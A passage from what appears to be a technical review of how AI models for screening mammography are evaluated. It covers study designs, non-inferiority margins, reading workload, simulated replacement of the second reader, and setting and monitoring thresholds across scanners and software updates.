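| What the ten would otherwise have done | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Sensitivity |
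|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading, for comparison | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| Caused symptoms before the next screen | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| Stayed hidden until the next screen | 100 | 30 | 77% |
| Never caused symptoms | 100 | 30 | 77% |

Sensitivity rises even when all ten women are treated unnecessarily, because the extra cancers are added to both the number found and the total number of cancers. The last two rows look the same, although early detection might help the women in one and can only harm those in the other. Waiting for the next screen doesn't fully distinguish the two groups either, because some harmless tumours would also have been found then.

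A fall in interval cancers is better evidence of benefit than a rise in cancers detected. *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021) prioritised interval cancers because preventing one is linked to benefit and by definition involves no overdiagnosis. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and double reading found 5.0, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The interval cancer rate was only 0.2 per 1,000 lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. On these figures, most of the extra cancers would have surfaced after more than two years or not at all.

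*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* treats the extra cancers as a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This makes overdiagnosis from finding more low-grade DCIS (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts) less likely. But some small invasive tumours also grow very slowly, so the paper's conclusion seems too firm. Kelly and colleagues classed 93% of the cancers that their simulated system added as higher risk, but that category is too broad to help here because it included every invasive cancer, whatever its grade.

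Deaths would be the decisive measure, and the UK NSC still wants randomised trials of new screening tests to count them. According to Labmedica's *Position statements outline evidence standards for multi cancer detection tests*, the committee said in its 2026 position statement that a fall in late-stage cancers can inform a judgement but cannot replace mortality, because nobody has a reliable way to validate such substitutes for screening.

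A deferral system for mammograms is easier to evaluate because it changes who reads an established test. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* cites a meta-analysis in which women who took part in organised mammography screening had about 20–30% lower breast cancer mortality. It is reasonable to apply that evidence to a system that finds the same kinds of cancer in the same proportions. For such systems, the 2021 interim guidance required only evidence of accuracy. If the mix of cancers changed significantly, it also required interval cancer rates or longer-term outcomes. The UK NSC has since withdrawn that guidance in favour of an evidence review and position statement. According to the UK NSC's *Use of AI in breast cancer screening*, the review found the evidence too weak to recommend AI for classifying mammograms.

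### Same women or separate groups

A paired study applies both ways of reading to the same women. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, used this design to compare two radiologists with one radiologist plus a model. Both methods find most of the cancers, so the comparison depends on the few that only one of them finds. A fairly small study can therefore be enough. De Vries and colleagues calculated that GEMINI needed only 65 cancers to test its main workflow, assuming the two methods would agree 95% of the time.

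However, a paired study can't directly compare the two methods' interval cancer rates, because a woman flagged by either method may be recalled and treated. Her cancer then can't become an interval cancer, even if the other method missed it. If one of the methods is only simulated, the study also can't show how readers would behave while using it. Giving readers old cases in a laboratory doesn't solve this, because radiologists perform quite differently there than in a clinic, according to the UK NSC's 2022 article.

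A randomised trial assigns each woman to one way of reading her mammogram. Its results reflect how readers behave in practice, and interval cancers can be counted separately in each group, but the trial has to be very large. MASAI enrolled nearly 106,000 women and still could not estimate the effect on interval cancers precisely.

Results from the two designs don't combine well. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study and estimates that 13% more cancers were detected, with a plausible range from 17% fewer to 55% more. The review advises readers not to use that figure, because the three trials addressed different questions.

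### How much worse counts as "no worse"

Many of these studies test for non-inferiority, so their conclusions depend on the margin they choose. Kelly and colleagues used a margin of five percentage points, which they call stringent compared with earlier screening research. Their model flagged 6.5% of women, while the first reader flagged 5.5%. The model's specificity was 0.9 points lower than the first reader's, which met the five-point margin but would not have met a margin of half a point.

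The same five-point margin also becomes looser as follow-up gets longer, because it amounts to 44 of the 876 cancers found at screening but 100 of the 2,001 cancers diagnosed within 39 months.

GEMINI used a relative margin of 10% for every measure, which is strict for the recall rate but almost meaningless for specificity. The recall rate could rise only from 4.5% to about 5%, while specificity could fall from about 96.5% to 87%, nearly quadrupling the false alarms. This didn't matter in GEMINI because the main workflow had better specificity than double reading, but a weaker system could pass the same test.

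The MASAI trial allowed for up to 20% more interval cancers with AI-supported screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore met its 20% margin, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

Before accepting a margin, a programme should work out how many people it represents. In the running example, a 20% rise in interval cancers and a five-point fall in sensitivity would each affect six more women per 10,000. The programme, not a statistician alone, should decide whether the reading time saved justifies that increase.

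### Counting the work

Studies usually measure workload by counting human reads, but a read can be half a minute with a normal mammogram or a long discussion of a difficult one. Kelly and colleagues simulated their model as a second reader and counted both kinds of work.

| | Double reading | Reader plus model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads before arbitration | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46% |
| Arbitrations | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60% |
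| Total if an arbitration equals two reads | 265,396 | 158,759 | −40% |
| Total if an arbitration equals five reads | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32% |

The team used the last row and reported a saving of 32%. That row's factor of five comes from a 2005 study in which an arbitration took 132 seconds and an ordinary read took 25. In Aberdeen, ordinary reads take 30 to 60 seconds and arbitrations take 60 to 120, which is closer to the factor of two in the third row. A hospital should time its own readers before relying on either factor.

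Local arbitration rules also matter. When Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with the same model at two centres, arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that reviewed only disagreements and by 22% at the one that reviewed every proposed recall. The second centre already had nearly three times as many arbitrations, so its percentage rise looks small.

GEMINI's main workflow saved 31% of reads if one person reviewed each of the model's extra flags, 25% if two did and 19% if three did. The model flagged 12.4% of examinations in this way, and double reading takes a little over two reads per examination, so each additional reviewer reduces the saving by about six percentage points. In practice, two or three senior readers reviewed each case. Counting reads somewhat overstates the burden, because 63% of these reviews took no more than 30 seconds, but it also doesn't show who does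 the work. Radiographers at some British services read mammograms but don't arbitrate, so a model could free their time while adding to the workload of radiologists, who are in short supply.

These savings apply only to examinations that the model can process. GEMINI's product could not read 10.4% of those it received. Including those examinations reduces the 31% saving to about 28% and the 19% saving to 17%. An IT fault also kept 29% of women's images from reaching the product. De Vries and colleagues reasonably left those women out of a study of accuracy, but a hospital with the same fault would need two people to read each of those examinations. Studies seldom report how many such failures they had. Only one of the seven in Zeng's review did, and it had none.

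Recalls create work that none of these counts include, and the 2021 interim guidance considered any system that increased recall unlikely to be cost-effective.

### What a study should report

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the minimum that a study of an AI test's accuracy should report. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes the test's intended use and how it fits into the workflow. For a deferral system, this should cover who reads the deferred cases and what happens when the model and a reader disagree. GEMINI followed the guideline. Because the guideline governs only reporting, a study can follow it and still use a short follow-up or a generous margin.

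Under NHS guidance for developers, screening decisions should also consider workload and whether a test works less well for a particular group. Differences between groups are difficult to check. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring a model's performance in one group to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. At the English detection rate, that means screening about 17,000 to 22,000 women from that group.

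## Testing on past mammograms: AI in place of the second reader

Before a programme replaces the second reader with a model, it can run the model on old mammograms and estimate what would have happened. This is cheap and puts no patient at risk, and most of the evidence on replacing the second reader comes from such tests. Their weak point is that the model flags some women whom both original readers cleared, and researchers have to assume what arbiters would have decided about them. Among the largest studies, the estimated effect on cancer detection ranges from a 9% loss to a 20% gain, and much of that variation seems to come from differences in this assumption.

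### Rebuilding a double reading from records

The researcher starts with both readers' original decisions and the result of any arbitration, then replaces the second reader's decision with the model's. If the first reader and the model both clear a woman, she counts as normal, and any cancer that only the second reader caught counts as missed. If both flag her, she goes to further tests, or to arbitration at centres that review every proposed recall. If they disagree, the researcher needs an arbitration result.

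Sometimes the records contain an arbiter's decision, because the second reader made the same choice as the model, but often they don't. In the running example, neither reader flagged 9,315 of the 10,000 women. Suppose the model flags 500 of them. Nobody discussed these women at the time or gave them further tests. The researcher can assume that arbiters would have dismissed all 500 flags, count a flag as a success whenever the woman later turned out to have cancer, or ask real readers to arbitrate the cases now.

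Three large simulations took the first approach, according to the 2026 meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. They used the historical arbitration result where there was one and the second reader's decision where there was not. A woman whom both readers had cleared therefore stays cleared, whatever the model found. Under this rule, the simulated system misses some of the cancers that only the second reader caught. It can detect an additional cancer only if the first reader had also flagged the woman but was overruled. This makes a fall in detection almost inevitable, and all three studies found one, of 4% in the studies led by Sharma and by Elhakim and 9% in the one led by Marinovich. Marinovich's group later showed that simulated arbitration understates the effect on both detection and recall.

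Every version also assumes that the first reader would have made the same decisions knowing that the other reader was a machine.

### What the 2021 review found lacking

Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021) left simulated combinations of model and radiologist out of *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*, a review that the UK NSC commissioned. They argued that such results do not reliably show how radiologists behave once a model is involved, and noted that the original papers often used them as headline figures.

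The remaining 12 studies covered 131,822 women, and none had tested a model prospectively in a working programme. In the three that compared models with radiologists' original decisions, 34 of 36 systems were less accurate than one radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two radiologists with consensus. Most of the 36 were entries in a single competition, tested on the same 68,008 Swedish women, so the count is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. But even the best entry had a specificity of only 88% when its threshold was set to match the first reader's sensitivity, compared with 96.7% for the first reader. Five small studies favoured the models, but they included only 1,086 women in total, and their radiologists were reading test sets in a laboratory.

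Freeman and colleagues also found that seven of the 12 studies had followed women with normal results for less than two years, and that only one had used a threshold set in advance. Researchers have since answered many of these objections. ScreenTrustCAD, MASAI, GEMINI and the German study PRAIM all took place in working screening programmes. The studies of old records by Kelly and colleagues and by Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months and set the model's threshold in advance, using data from other women at the same services. Warren's team also asked readers to carry out the missing arbitrations.

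### Arbitrating 8,732 cases afresh

Warren and colleagues took the records of 50,000 women, half from each of two London centres. After exclusions, 45,602 remained, of whom 723 had a cancer diagnosed within 39 months. For every woman, the team compared double reading by the first reader and the original second reader with reading by the first reader and Google's model. Wherever the centre's own rule called for arbitration, a pair of readers decided the case again. Double reading needed 3,449 arbitrations, and reading with the model needed 5,283.

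The 22 readers came from the same two centres and worked at their usual screens. They could see any earlier mammograms. Research radiographers had copied the original readers' notes so that nothing revealed the outcome. When the model was the second reader, the arbiters saw the first reader's notes and the boxes the model had drawn around suspicious areas.

The team repeated the arbitrations for ordinary double reading, even though the original results were on file. Of the 352 cancers that the two centres had found at that screen, the new arbiters dismissed 26. They also recalled 21 women whose cancers the centres had not found at the time. If the team had compared new arbitration with the model against the original arbitration without it, this variation between arbiters could have been mistaken for an effect of the model.

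After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with the model and 48.0% with two human readers, a difference of nine more cancers detected with the model. Specificity was 96.8% with the model and 96.5% without it. The model's effect on sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better. The study used the generous five-point margin discussed earlier, but the result would also have met a one-point margin, which makes it much more convincing than the usual claim of non-inferiority.

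Screen reads fell by 46%, but arbitration rose, as noted earlier, by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. Warren and colleagues put the overall saving in reading time at 40%, counting each arbitration as five reads. That figure is too high because they divided the time saved by the time for screen reads alone, leaving out the time already spent on arbitration under double reading, and ignored the women whose images the model can't process. With both included, the same counts give a saving of 31%, close to the 32% in the study by Kelly and colleagues. If an arbitration takes only twice as long as a read, as in Aberdeen, the saving is 39%.

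### The early detections that arbitration removed

The long follow-up allowed the team to check whether the model could lead to earlier diagnoses. The table shows how many cancers were flagged by at least one of the two readers (human or model) and how many were still recalled after arbitration. Both counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| When the cancer was found | Total | Two readers: flagged | Two readers: recalled | Reader and model: flagged | Reader and model: recalled |
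|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At that screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screens | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screen | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Before arbitration, one human reader and the model had together flagged 124 of the cancers that were diagnosed later, while two human readers had flagged 51. After arbitration, the figures were 31 and 21, so the difference in early detections fell from 73 to 10.

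The arbiters had a hard job because 93% of the women whose cases they reviewed were healthy. They overruled the model on 93 women with cancer, often after looking at earlier mammograms, which the model does not read. They also overruled it on 2,307 healthy women, or about 25 for every cancer they dismissed. Without arbitration, screening with the model as second reader would have had a specificity of 88.2%. About one healthy woman in eight would have been recalled, which would soon fill a programme's clinics.

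Experts had marked the true position of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women whose cases were dismissed. For 36 of those 84, the model had drawn its boxes somewhere else, so these dismissals were not missed opportunities.

The conditions were still artificial. The arbiters knew when they were judging the model's output and that no patient depended on their answer. Only one of the 22 had used such a product before. With experience, they might accept more of the model's correct flags, but also more of its false ones.

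### Why the simulation promised more

Kelly and colleagues tested the same model on the records of 115,973 women at five services. They estimated that replacing the second reader with the model would raise detection by 17.7% if every proposed recall went to arbitration, and by 20.2% if only disagreements did. The first reader and the model together detected 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the human readers had detected. This appears to be a far better result than nine extra cancers among 723.

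From old records, the team could model how many women with cancer would go forward to arbitration or further tests, but not what arbiters would then decide. It therefore counted a cancer as detected once a person or the model had flagged it.

The two London centres are also among the five services in the larger study, so the results can be compared at the same stage. The table shows that 473 cancers were flagged before arbitration with the model and 403 without it, a gain of 17%. The gain was 16% at the centre where every proposed recall went to arbitration and 19% at the centre where only disagreements did, which is close to the simulated figures. After arbitration, the gain was under 3%. The studies' findings about the model are therefore consistent, but one study measured its effect before arbitration and the other measured it afterwards. Only the figure after arbitration describes what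 women would have experienced.

Some of the simulated gain would have been lost even if the arbiters had trusted the model more. In London, the model flagged 27% of interval cancers and 29% of those found at the next screen, but it marked the right spot in only 16% and 15%, respectively. A simulation that counts whole examinations treats all the flagged cancers as detected, even when the model didn't mark the right spot.

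The model might be especially useful for women attending for the first time. In the larger study, it flagged 7.1% of these 16,104 women, while the first reader flagged 11.8%. It also found slightly more cancers, 10.0 per 1,000 against 9.2, though that difference could be due to chance. At later screens, the model flagged more women than the readers did. Readers have no earlier images to compare at a first screen, and the model had none at any screen. A programme that wanted to start cautiously could replace the second reader at first screens only, where the extra arbitrations would probably be fewest.

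### Skipping the second read when the first is normal

French practice allows a simpler test. *Aggressive primary treatments with favourable 5-year survival for screen-interval breast cancers* explains that a mammogram in France goes to a second reader only if the first reader judged it normal or benign. The second reader looks for anything the first one missed. A model could identify the examinations where that check is hardly worth doing.

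Benoît Mesurolle and colleagues tested this with MammoScreen on 55,589 examinations of 42,419 women. According to RT Medical, the mammograms date from 2015 to 2019 and the paper appeared in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. The model rated 76.6% of examinations as low risk. Murphy reports in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* that 183 additional recalls led to 12 cancer diagnoses, one of them in the low-risk group.

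Murphy attributes the additional recalls to the model, but this is hard to reconcile with one of the cancers being in the group the model rated low risk. A registry record reproduced by Syfrah describes a study of the same size that aimed to remove some examinations from second reading after a normal or benign first read. More likely, the human second readers made the 183 recalls. If so, second reading found one cancer in about 42,600 low-risk examinations and 11 in the other 13,000.

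This design avoids the arbitration problem because the model never adds a flag, so the researcher doesn't have to guess how anyone would respond to one. The second reader's real decision is on file for every examination the model would have removed from second reading. The miss rate is still uncertain, because one missed cancer out of 12 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 38%, and the 12 exclude any cancers that both readers missed. Removing 77% of second reads reduces total reading by about 38%, since the first reader still reads every examination.

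### Thirteen studies pooled

The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* covers 13 studies with about 1.03 million examinations. On average, detection was 1% higher with AI than without it and recall was unchanged, but these averages mean little because the studies used AI in such different ways. The review's separate results for each arrangement are more useful. Plausible ranges are in brackets.

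| Arrangement | Change in cancers detected | Change in recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Model replaces one reader | −2% (−8% to +5%) | +12% (−10% to +39%) |
| Model sorts examinations by risk | +2% (−2% to +7%) | −11% (−18% to −4%) |
| Model marks images for the reader | +31% (−10% to +91%) | −3% (−28% to +31%) |

The review concludes that sorting is the better choice because it reduces both reading and recalls. But in most of these studies, the model cleared low-risk examinations that no person would have read, so the review is comparing a cautious arrangement with a much less cautious one. Detection results were also close across the studies, partly because the researchers had chosen thresholds that would preserve detection. The review puts the reduction in initial reads at 44% to 70%, although its table includes an American study with a reduction of only 19%.

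A Danish simulation made a fairer comparison by testing the arrangements on the same population. Replacing the second reader with AI cut the workload by 48.7% and lowered sensitivity by 1.5%, according to RSNA. Letting the model clear low-risk examinations and recall high-risk ones by itself cut the workload by 49.7% and slightly improved detection. The workload savings are so similar that a programme would need another reason to stop having a person look at every mammogram.

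Another problem with the pooled figure for replacing one reader is that it combines studies that settled disagreements in different ways. Comparing some of these studies with the two British ones shows how much this matters.

| What happens to the model's extra flags | Study | Change in cancers detected |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader's old decision stands | Sharma, Elhakim, Marinovich | −4%, −4%, −9% |
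| Every flagged cancer counts | Kelly and colleagues | +18% to +20% |
| Readers arbitrate old cases afresh | Warren and colleagues | +3% |
| Readers decide in live screening | ScreenTrustCAD | +4% |

The studies used different models, thresholds and lengths of follow-up, so the assumption about arbitration can't explain every difference in their results. But the two studies in which people made the decisions had similar results, which fell between the extremes of the simulations. People running a programme with only simulated results can reasonably expect detection to stay about the same.

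The amount of arbitration is harder to predict. In the pooled studies, it ranged from 21% less than under double reading, in ScreenTrustCAD, to about four times as much, in Marinovich's Australian data. The threshold accounts for part of this variation. A stricter threshold cut the Australian increase from 305% to 113%. In Elhakim's Danish data, a stricter threshold cut the increase from 78% to 38%, but simulated detection fell from 5.5 to 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women.

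## Setting thresholds at a new site and checking them in use

A manufacturer sets a model's threshold using mammograms from a particular group of hospitals. At a new hospital, the same threshold can flag far more or far fewer women than expected, even when the model still ranks cancers above normal examinations as well as before. The hospital can often correct this by choosing a new threshold from its own records. It then has to notice when a new scanner, a software update or a change in the women attending makes that threshold wrong too.

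### How a threshold fails when the ranking holds

The AUC, the usual measure of ranking, is how often a cancer scores higher than a normal examination. Suppose a new scanner raises every score by the same amount. Every pair keeps its order, so the AUC stays the same, but examinations that used to score just below the threshold now score above it. If the rise equaled the gap between the invented model's two thresholds, the high threshold would flag 3,000 of the 10,000 women instead of 600. It would also catch 108 cancers instead of 90, so anyone looking only at sensitivity would think the model had improved.

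Riveira-Martin, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system*, found a milder case. At the same threshold, the product they tested had a sensitivity of 90.1% and a specificity of 86.4% on Siemens scanners, compared with 81.8% and 89.7% on another make. The AUC was almost the same, at 0.93 and 0.92.

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was tuned on and those it is now used on. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) measured how several kinds of shift affect three AI products. They set each threshold so that the product found as many cancers as double reading had in a deliberately unsuitable sample of Swedish mammograms, then applied that threshold to the intended group. The ranges below cover the three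 products.

| Threshold set on | Threshold used on | Change in cancers detected | Change in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips scanners | GE scanners | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |
| GE scanners | Philips scanners | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
| Women aged 40–49 | All women, 40–74 | +19% to +36% | +130% to +232% |
| Women aged 50–69 | All women, 40–74 | +6% to +7% | +26% to +37% |
| Women with dense breasts | All women | +8% to +16% | +44% to +80% |
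| Recent cancers and older healthy cases | All years | +17% to +19% | +87% to +130% |

The case in the first row is the most dangerous because one product would have detected a third fewer cancers, while the fall in false positives would have looked like an improvement. Age matters because all three products did worse on women in their forties than on women over 70, so they needed a low threshold to match the readers in the younger group. The fourth row shows roughly what would happen if Sweden, which screens women from 40 to 74, copied a threshold set on the British age range.

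If fewer women at a new site have cancer but the women are otherwise alike, a threshold still flags the same share of cancers and the same share of healthy women, but a larger share of the flags are false. At the invented model's high threshold, there are nearly six false flags for each cancer caught. With half as many cancers, there would be more than 11, and a programme might reasonably want a stricter threshold.

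A longer screening interval raises the disease rate, because more cancers have time to grow between screens. Routine reading in Aberdeen found 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in an earlier study and 9.7 during GEMINI. De Vries and colleagues suggest that delays during the pandemic may have contributed to the increase.

### A software update in Aberdeen

The earlier Aberdeen study tested how well a commercial product would transfer to a UK regional programme. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran it on 55,916 examinations from 2016 to 2019. At the vendor's preset threshold, the model would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%. Its AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the examinations well. The vendor had calibrated the product on an older Hologic scanner, the Lorad Selenia, but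 had not evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions machines used in Aberdeen.

The researchers gave the vendor 16,204 of the examinations, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer, to set a local threshold. When they applied it month by month, the model's recall rate jumped on four of the five scanners. Each jump coincided with an update to the scanner's software. Monthly recall rates ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the update and from 23.8% to 38.6% after it. The first reader's recall rate hardly changed. Because the updates came at different times, a change in the women attending is unlikely to explain the jumps.

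The vendor therefore set one threshold for each software version, 0.27 for the old and 0.43 for the new. On the 45,444 examinations not used to set them, the model's recall rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0%, and its sensitivity for cancers found at screening fell from 98.3% to 91.4%. With the new thresholds, the model falsely flagged about 16,000 fewer healthy women but missed 21 more cancers, or roughly 760 false flags avoided for each additional cancer missed. It still flagged more than twice as many women as the first reader, who flagged 5.4% and had a sensitivity of 86.1%. Recalibration made the product usable alongside readers, but using it would still have created a lot of arbitration.

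Updates like this are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 UK mammography machines. Each of the seven machine models had between two and seven software versions in use, and Siemens machines used from 80% to 150% of the standard X-ray dose. One department had followed 26 Hologic machines since 2011, and they ran between two and six software versions at any one time. The audit covered only settings, so it can't show how many of these differences would change an AI model's scores.

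Even specialists can struggle to identify which update caused a change. Mackenzie's team attributes the jump in Aberdeen to version 1.10.0.412, but the Aberdeen researchers attribute it to version 1.8. Manufacturers' release notes can be incomplete, and a hospital cannot always reverse an update that turns out badly.

### Live results in London, Chicago and San Francisco

Kelly and colleagues followed their study of old records with a silent trial, in which a model runs on live cases but its output is not used in patient care. The trial covered 9,266 women at two London services in the winter of 2023–24. The team had set each service's threshold using its older records. After about two weeks, the model was flagging far more women than the first readers were, so the team made the threshold stricter.

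| | Service 1: model | Service 1: first reader | Service 2: model | Service 2: first reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| New threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10% | 4.7% |

The aim was to keep the model's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. The new threshold achieved this at the first service but not at the second, where the gap was still more than five points. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older records, but only 73 cancers had been found and follow-up lasted three months.

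In the eight years between the tuning data and the live cases, the services had changed some of their scanners. The readers had also become more specific, which made the target harder to meet. The effect of the scanner was already visible in the older records, where the model flagged 10.9% of women imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on the Lorad Selenia. The Aberdeen study involved the same two Hologic machines, and a different company's model erred in the same direction. A vendor's assurance that a product works "on Hologic" is therefore too vague to rely on.

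An American trial had a similarly unexpected result with a model that only changed the order of reading. Friedewald, Sieniek and colleagues (2025), in *Triaging mammography with Artificial Intelligence*, wanted radiologists in Chicago to read the most suspicious mammograms within 30 minutes, while the woman was still in the building. On the hospital's own records from 2000 to 2018, their threshold would have prioritised 14.4% of examinations. In use it prioritised 29%, twice the planned amount of urgent reading. The team kept the threshold fixed to keep the study simple. They later calculated that a threshold prioritising 10% would still have included two of the three cancers in the group that received the faster service, but three cancers are too few to base a threshold on.

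Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026) came closer to their plan with another model in *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*. They set a threshold to pick out the top 10% of 114,229 mammograms taken at a San Francisco hospital between 2006 and 2023. In use, the model flagged 12.7%, which meant about a quarter more urgent cases than planned. More recent data may have helped them get closer, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

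When de Vries's group returned to Aberdeen for GEMINI, they paused all changes to the scanners' hardware and software. The vendor also advised recalibrating the model first, but time and governance rules prevented this, so the team reused thresholds derived from the earlier records. The model flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. A pause can protect a seven-month study, but a screening service can't postpone equipment changes for years.

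### Choosing a local threshold

A hospital should start with a sample of its own past cases whose outcomes it knows. For the London study by Warren and colleagues, Google set the threshold using 10,000 cases from each centre. Google told the researchers it would do the same before clinical use at any NHS centre.

Running the model on so many images is expensive, and most of them are normal. Schurz and colleagues tested a smaller sample of 867 cancers and 4,334 healthy examinations from one year. They gave each healthy examination more weight to restore the true proportions, and got nearly the same results as with all of the roughly 40,000 healthy examinations. The cancers and healthy examinations have to come from the same scanners and period, or the hospital risks the error in the last row of the Swedish table.

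A short follow-up favours readers over a model, and it also distorts the choice of threshold. In the Swedish data, double reading had a sensitivity of 93% for cancers diagnosed within one year and 54% for those diagnosed within three, so a model would need a very low threshold to match the one-year figure. But three years of follow-up requires images that are at least three years old, and the scanners may have changed since then.

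A silent trial on current images can check whether a threshold set on old cases still flags the intended share of women. A few weeks are enough, because counting the women flagged doesn't require knowing who has cancer. The trial can also expose technical faults, such as the one that kept many women's images from reaching the model in GEMINI.

The hospital should decide what it will accept before it sees the results. Kelly's team set limits of the two-point gap in recall rate and a predicted arbitration rate less than 2.5 times the usual one. Chung's team chose the share of women that their clinic could see on the same day. Some researchers instead use the Youden index, a standard formula that picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This is the same as setting CoDoC's weight λ to 0.5. In the running example, it counts one missed cancer as equal to about 82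 false flags, even if the programme would weigh them differently.

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, used this formula on 22,673 examinations from a Swiss screening programme with three makes of scanner. They compared one threshold for all scanners, a score of 23 out of 100, with a separate threshold for each.

| Scanner | Own threshold | Women flagged: shared threshold | Women flagged: own threshold | Sensitivity: shared threshold | Sensitivity: own threshold |
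|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 37 | 23.5% | 12.9% | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| GE | 30 | 22.7% | 17.2% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 16 | 5.0% | 8.4% | 65.7% | 77.1% |
| All | | 18.6% | 12.7% | 83.8% | 85.4% |

Separate thresholds cut the number of flagged women by almost a third. On Philips scanners, the model still missed nearly a quarter of the cancers, but double reading missed only about 6%. The true results may be a little worse, because Blum and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same cases, and only 35 of the cancers were on Philips images. The three products in the Swedish study did better on Philips images than on GE ones, so a hospital can't assume that a correction for one product will suit another.

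A new threshold can't improve a poor ranking. If the ranking is poor on one scanner, the hospital can keep two human readers for that scanner or ask the vendor to retrain the model. The same limit applies outside mammography. In the glaucoma study by Wundram and Baumgartner, none of the models performed well on photographs from a new camera. *Development and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools to estimate volumetric breast density* (2026) describes software that measures breast density. Its developers trained a separate model for each scanner make and warn that applying one set of risk thresholds to the raw outputs could give inconsistent results.

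A hospital using a deferral rule with two cut-offs has to check both. If a scanner change raises the scores, the model clears fewer women and readers get more work. If it lowers them, the model clears women who should have been deferred to readers. CoDoC required this kind of retuning when it moved to a new American population. After any equipment change, it is safest to have two people read that scanner's examinations while the model runs silently on them again.

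### What weekly figures can reveal

Sensitivity is the most important figure to measure once the model is in use, and it takes the longest. A service that screens 500 women a week and finds 8 cancers per 1,000 will find 40 cancers in ten weeks. If the model flags 36 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 77% to 96%. Narrowing that range to about five points either side would take roughly 140 cancers, or eight months of screening. This count also leaves out interval cancers.

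The share of women flagged is much quicker to check. If the model normally flags 5%, it flags about 25 women in an average week, and chance alone would rarely take that above 40. A jump to 11% would mean about 55 flags, which staff would notice within a week. A rise from 5% to 6% adds only five flags a week and would take two or three months to confirm.

Staff need to check these figures separately for each scanner. Suppose a service has five scanners, each used for 100 women a week, with 5% flagged on each. If an update raises the share to 15% on one scanner, the weekly total goes from 25 to 35, which could be chance, but the rise from 5 to 15 on the updated scanner is very unlikely to be.

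Comparing the model with the first reader also helps to explain why the model is flagging more women. Kelly and colleagues saw large week-to-week changes in the mix of women attending, which may be the cause if the reader is flagging more women too. If only the model is flagging more, as in Aberdeen, the cause is more likely to be a change in the images.

A steady flag rate is weak evidence that the model still finds cancer. In the service above, about 4 of the 25 women flagged each week have cancer. If the model began missing every cancer, it would still flag about 21 women, well within the normal range. A low rate can also be misleading. On Philips scanners in the Swiss data, the shared threshold flagged 5.0% of women, by far the closest to the programme's actual recall rate, but missed 12 of the 33 cancers that readers had found there.

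Holding the flag rate constant can also do harm. An automatic correction could adjust the new scores until their distribution matched the old one. This would work if only the scanner had changed, but if more women had cancer, perhaps because screening had been delayed, it would leave some of the cancers unflagged.

A service therefore needs other checks. Plotting all the scores, not just the flags, can expose a shift sooner. In the Swiss study, the median score was 3 on Philips scanners and 10 on Siemens ones. Reviewing every cancer that a reader found but the model cleared may reveal a pattern long before it shows up in the statistics, but only if people still read those examinations. De Vries and colleagues suggest scanning realistic artificial breasts, called phantoms, after equipment changes. British departments already use a phantom for routine quality control, but it doesn't look much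 like a breast, so a model may respond differently to it than to images of patients.

Differences between groups of women are even harder to monitor. Kelly's team had only two months of data from two services, which was too little to draw any conclusion about fairness, and British screening records often don't include a woman's ethnicity.

### Who may change a threshold

The vendor supplied the thresholds in both Aberdeen studies, and in GEMINI it offered six preset ones. The first study notes that hospitals could respond faster if they could adjust the threshold themselves, but that many would lack the cases or the expertise to do it well. It proposes a national framework with representative data. Device rules may also limit what a hospital can change.

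In a sensible division of work, the screening programme sets the acceptable recall rate and loss of sensitivity, the vendor calculates a threshold that meets them, and someone independent tests it on cases the vendor hasn't seen. The first Aberdeen study came close to this, because the university's analysts tested the vendor's thresholds in a data store that the vendor could not access. Medical physicists also need to be involved because they are often the first to know about a scanner update, although Mackenzie and colleagues say that physicists seldom test image processing routinely.

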